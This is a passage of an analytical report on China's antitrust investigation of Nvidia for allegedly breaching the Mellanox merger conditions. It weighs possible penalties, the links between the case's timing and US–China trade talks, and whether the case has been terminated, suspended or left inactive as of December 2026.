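The Qualcomm case is therefore most useful for interpreting "10%", and the Western Digital case for judging what counts as breaking a condition. Neither shows how large a fine SAMR would impose for breaching merger conditions under the current law. A fine on Nvidia above 5 million yuan would be much larger than those in any of these merger cases.

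### Orders other than fines

SAMR's orders could affect Nvidia more than a fine would. If a merger may restrict competition, Article 58 requires SAMR to order the companies to stop implementing it, sell shares or assets, transfer businesses or take "other necessary measures" to restore the situation before the merger.

SAMR has used this power to undo a completed deal. In July 2025 it told YT Pharma and a Mr Guo to transfer their indirect shareholdings in another drug company, HT Pharma, to an unaffiliated buyer within about six months. Mondaq's *China's first unwinding order* reports that average prices for HT Pharma's papaverine injections rose by more than 400% the year before the 2019 acquisition and by another 60–65% after it.

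An order to sell Mellanox would be much harder to enforce. Neither company is Chinese, so SAMR's main leverage is access to the Chinese market. Nvidia's networking revenue was $31.4 billion in fiscal 2026, well above its total revenue from China. Nvidia could reasonably decide to leave China rather than give up that business, so a full unwinding of the deal seems unlikely.

A narrower order is more plausible, such as SAMR requiring Nvidia to run its networking sales in China separately from its GPU sales. That would bring the market closer to its state before the merger. An order to supply unrestricted GPUs would not work, because Nvidia still could not export them without US licences. Besides possible orders about networking, Nvidia's annual report warns of restrictions on its ability to do business.

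SAMR can also change the conditions. Article 55 of its rules allows it to review them while they are in force, on its own initiative or at the company's request. It must consider, among other factors, whether carrying out a condition has become unnecessary or impossible. Nvidia could argue that US export controls have made full compliance with the supply condition impossible.

Nvidia could apparently have asked SAMR to change the conditions from April 2023, when the review rules took effect. This weakens the argument that Nvidia was trapped until April 2026. However, SAMR did not have to agree, and it is not publicly known whether Nvidia asked.

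The law also allows something like a settlement. Under Article 53, SAMR may suspend an investigation if the company promises measures to eliminate the consequences of its conduct, and may close the case once the company has kept its promises. SAMR's merger rules do not mention this option for breaches of conditions. It could still be available, since Article 53 applies to "monopolistic practices", which under the law include mergers that may restrict competition.

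Customers who lost money because of such practices can sue for damages under Article 60. Public prosecutors can also bring a civil case if the practices harmed the public interest. A Chinese cloud company would have to show how much of its loss came from Nvidia's conduct rather than from the US restrictions, and that would be difficult.

Before imposing a penalty, SAMR must tell Nvidia what it proposes and why. Nvidia then has five working days to respond or request a hearing, and can later challenge the decision through administrative reconsideration or in court. SAMR does not have to publish its full decision, but Article 64 of the law requires it to enter any penalty in the company's credit record and make it public. SAMR could still negotiate with Nvidia privately before deciding.

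## The case in US–China trade talks, and its status since November 2025

SAMR opened the Nvidia case and announced its preliminary finding when US–China trade tensions were high, and many observers concluded that Beijing was using the case as leverage in trade talks. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would terminate its investigations of American chip companies. More than a year later, SAMR has not announced a final decision on Nvidia, and there is no public sign that it has formally closed the case.

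### When SAMR acted

On 2 December 2024 the US government tightened its export controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. SAMR announced the Nvidia investigation on 9 December.

The preliminary finding came on 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese officials were meeting in Madrid. Bloomberg Government described it as a surprise announcement before the second day of talks. The two countries' tariff truce, agreed in May and extended in August, was due to expire in November. Over the same weekend, China opened an anti-dumping investigation into whether Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and other American firms were selling another type of chip at unfairly low prices. According to Fortune (2025), analysts saw both moves as attempts to gain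 leverage in the talks.

SAMR's other cases against American companies in this period followed a similar pattern.

| Date | SAMR's action | Trade event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 | Opens Nvidia investigation | US tightened chip controls on 2 December |
| 4 February 2025 | Opens Google investigation | New US tariffs on Chinese goods took effect that day |
| 4 April 2025 | Opens investigation of the chemicals company DuPont | President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April |
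| 22 July 2025 | Suspends DuPont investigation | Trade talks in Stockholm began on 28 July |
| 15 September 2025 | Announces preliminary finding on Nvidia | Trade talks in Madrid |
| 10 October 2025 | Opens Qualcomm investigation | China announced new rare-earth export controls on 9 October |

SAMR suspended the DuPont case less than four months after opening it, just before a round of talks. That timing looks more like bargaining than a general loss of patience with American companies, which could have been the explanation if SAMR had only opened cases when relations were bad.

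The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2025 that SAMR had reached its conclusion about Nvidia weeks earlier and held it back until the talks. SAMR has not confirmed this. If the report is right, the announcement was timed for its effect on the negotiations.

### Leverage or law enforcement?

China officially describes the investigation as ordinary law enforcement. SAMR's two announcements cite the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 approval and do not mention trade, and the case has followed the steps in SAMR's rules.

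This account is more plausible than the timing alone might suggest. Nvidia accepted the conditions in 2020, long before these talks, and one required it to keep supplying China. From 2022 it could no longer freely sell its best chips there. Even a competition agency with no interest in trade policy might well have asked whether Nvidia was still complying with the conditions.

But such an agency would probably have asked sooner. The A100 and H100 restrictions were more than two years old when SAMR opened the case, and nothing Nvidia is known to have done in late 2024 explains the timing. SAMR might have received a complaint or a report from a monitoring trustee that autumn, but it has not mentioned one. It also published no facts to support its finding.

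SAMR disclosed much more about its Qualcomm case. It opened that investigation because Qualcomm had bought Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let vehicles communicate, without notifying the agency. Two days later, SAMR said it had told Qualcomm in March 2024 that the deal needed its approval. According to SAMR, Qualcomm replied that it was dropping the deal, then completed it in June 2025 without informing the agency. The accusation was specific enough for an outsider to assess, and SAMR said Qualcomm did not dispute the basic facts. The timing was at least as suspicious as in the Nvidia case, but a government can use a well-founded case as leverage too.

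The two explanations are compatible. Officials might have doubted Nvidia's compliance for years and acted only when a case became useful. SAMR reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, so it is not independent of the government that negotiates with Washington. Its staff could investigate the case properly while more senior officials decided when to open it, when to announce a finding and whether to impose a fine.

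### How much the timing proves

Between the opening of the case and the preliminary finding, the two governments held four rounds of trade talks, in Geneva, London, Stockholm and Madrid. They met on about eight of the 280 days in that period, and China announced the finding in September on one of those days. A randomly chosen date would have had about a 3% chance of falling on a day of talks, so the timing could be a coincidence, but that is not a very good explanation.

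The same calculation works less well for the December opening, because the United States and China announced so many tariffs, export rules and countermeasures in these months that almost any date would fall within a week or two of one. The opening looks suspicious mainly because the American measure also concerned AI chips and because SAMR acted similarly in other cases.

MLex's *China announces escalation of Nvidia probe during US trade talks in Spain* (2025) adds that the length of the preliminary review made the announcement seem more like a strategic signal. After nine months, SAMR could presumably have waited another week. But one would also expect a long review if SAMR's staff were doing real work on a difficult case.

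Even if Beijing chose the date for its effect on the talks, that is little evidence of whether Nvidia broke the conditions. The Financial Times report slightly strengthens SAMR's position, because if the agency had reached its conclusion weeks before Madrid, it did not invent that conclusion for the meeting. It could still have reached the conclusion under political pressure.

The US treated the case as part of the negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "poor timing" of the Nvidia investigation came up during the talks in Madrid, according to Capital Brief. His remark shows that the two sides discussed the case, but not that China offered to drop it in exchange for concessions.

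### What the two governments said they had agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Two days later, the White House published a *Fact Sheet* with its account of what they had agreed. According to the *Fact Sheet*, China promised to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, whether these were antitrust, anti-monopoly or anti-dumping cases.

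The commitment appears to include Nvidia's case, since Nvidia is an American chip company under an anti-monopoly investigation. The White House did not name the company, but an unnamed US official said the commitment covered it.

The White House gave no date by which China would terminate the investigations, and did not say whether each company would receive a formal decision. Several other commitments in the same document are more definite. China would suspend the retaliatory tariffs it had imposed since 4 March 2025, buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of the year and keep certain tariff exclusions valid until 31 December 2026. The United States would keep its higher reciprocal tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026.

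Under another commitment, China was to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken in retaliation since 4 March 2025. This probably does not cover the Nvidia case, which SAMR opened three months before that date. The American claim that China promised to end the case therefore depends on the sentence about semiconductor investigations.

The headline of Lowenkron (2025), *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms*, says China will suspend the investigations, but the article, like the White House, says China will terminate them. Suspension would be a much weaker commitment, because an agency can resume a suspended investigation. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Lowenkron's request for comment.

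China's account does not include the same commitment. On 30 October its Ministry of Commerce described the tariff reductions and the one-year suspension of various trade measures in some detail. It also said the two sides had reached consensus on several other matters, including the handling of individual cases involving companies. The ministry did not name the companies, mention SAMR or promise to terminate any investigation.

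The phrase about individual cases could well refer to Nvidia, which would fit the American account, but it could also refer to Qualcomm or to Chinese companies in trouble with the US government. "Handling" a case could mean closing it, suspending it or just dealing with it more quietly. The Chinese statement therefore makes it more likely that the negotiators discussed company cases, but it does not confirm what the White House announced.

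If China did promise to end the Nvidia case, that would be good evidence that Beijing regarded the case as negotiable. The White House goes further and calls China's actions against American chipmakers "retaliation". But governments also bargain with measures that have a real purpose. In the same deal, the United States agreed to suspend for one year a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, and few American officials would accept that this rule had been only a bargaining chip.

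### Terminated, suspended, inactive or open

Nvidia's position depends on what, if anything, SAMR did after the deal.

| Possible status | What it would mean for Nvidia | What should be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Terminated | SAMR could not fine it in this case | A closing notice, or a changed risk warning from Nvidia |
| Formally suspended | SAMR could resume the case in certain circumstances | A suspension notice, or a disclosure by Nvidia |
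| Inactive | No present danger, but SAMR could return to the case at any time | Nothing |
| Open and active | A fine or an order could follow | Perhaps nothing until SAMR announces its next step |

A formal suspension gives a company some protection. Under Article 53 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, SAMR must resume a suspended investigation if the company breaks its promises, if the facts behind the suspension change substantially, or if the company supplied incomplete or false information. No such list applies to a case that is merely inactive, so SAMR could resume it because of a new American chip rule without giving a reason.

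The evidence that China terminated the investigation is rather weak. It consists mainly of the White House's statement that China *would* terminate the investigations, which doesn't show that China kept its promise. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that SAMR had yet to announce its final findings (*Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval*). *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reported the same that day, but it drew on Reuters and so adds little independent support.

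SAMR could drop the case without reaching final findings, so the lack of them does not rule out a termination. But both articles summarise the history of the case at some length and would probably have mentioned a formal end to the investigation, and neither mentions a closing notice. SAMR did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Nvidia's filings are better evidence that the case continued after the November 2025 trade deal. In February, May and August 2026, the company was still telling investors about the preliminary finding and what might happen if regulators concluded that it had broken the Mellanox conditions. If SAMR had told Nvidia that the case was over, the company would have had good reason to say so, because investors would want to know that it no longer faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion.

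Nvidia updated its account of the H200 tariff between its May and August reports, so it would probably also have noted the end of the antitrust case, although companies do leave old warnings in place. The filings cannot show what has happened since 26 August, because Nvidia has not yet filed its next quarterly report.

By contrast, Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told the House committees under oath that China had dropped or suspended such cases. He should know more about this than almost anyone outside SAMR. However, dropping a case and suspending it would have very different consequences for Nvidia, and he was speaking about such cases in general, without saying specifically that SAMR had closed this one.

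Teter's testimony can be reconciled with the filings. SAMR might have stopped work on the case after the trade deal without issuing a decision. Teter could then fairly describe it as dropped or suspended, and Nvidia would still be right to warn investors about it. He might also have been relying on the White House's announcement. Or SAMR may have closed the case between late August and December 2026, after Nvidia's last report, though it would be odd for it to carry out a November 2025 promise so late and without any announcement.

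### What SAMR has done in other cases

SAMR announced its suspension of the politically sensitive DuPont case in a short public notice. The news that China had dropped its Google investigation came from the Financial Times, in September 2025. The lack of a SAMR notice about Nvidia is therefore not conclusive evidence that the case is still active.

The Qualcomm case is the closest comparison for the effect of the November deal, because the White House's wording covers both companies and SAMR opened the case less than three weeks before the two presidents met. But formally closing it would not end the Nvidia investigation. The Qualcomm case might also have been easier for SAMR to settle, because it concerned a single alleged failure to notify a completed deal. In Nvidia's case, SAMR would have to decide what the company's continuing duty to supply China requires while US export controls remain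 in force.

### Where the case stands in December 2026

The Nvidia investigation is most likely formally open but inactive. This fits the filings, Teter's testimony and the lack of any announced decision. It also fits SAMR's apparent failure to meet its own time limit for a further investigation, which by a simple count ran out in February 2026.

SAMR may still be working on the case, though. It was also publicly silent for nine months before September 2025, when it announced a finding that surprised the market. Its silence since then has lasted longer, more than 14 months, but is otherwise similar. The trade deal and Teter's testimony make inactivity more likely this time.

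An inactive case would let Beijing tell Washington that it had stopped pursuing Nvidia while keeping the finding available for the next dispute. SAMR would also avoid having to explain how a company can supply chips that its own government forbids it to export. Nvidia would escape a fine for now, but the finding could count against it if it asked SAMR to lift the 2020 conditions.

Those conditions bind Nvidia regardless of the investigation's status, and the White House did not list their removal among China's commitments. Even after ending the investigation, SAMR could open a new one if it believed Nvidia was still breaking them.

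A new US export-control law could soon show whether the case is dormant. In early December 2026 the leaders of two House committees called for such a law by the end of the month, and the Associated Press reported that Vice President JD Vance also wanted lawmakers to strengthen the controls. If Beijing uses the case as leverage, the new law would be an obvious occasion to revive it.
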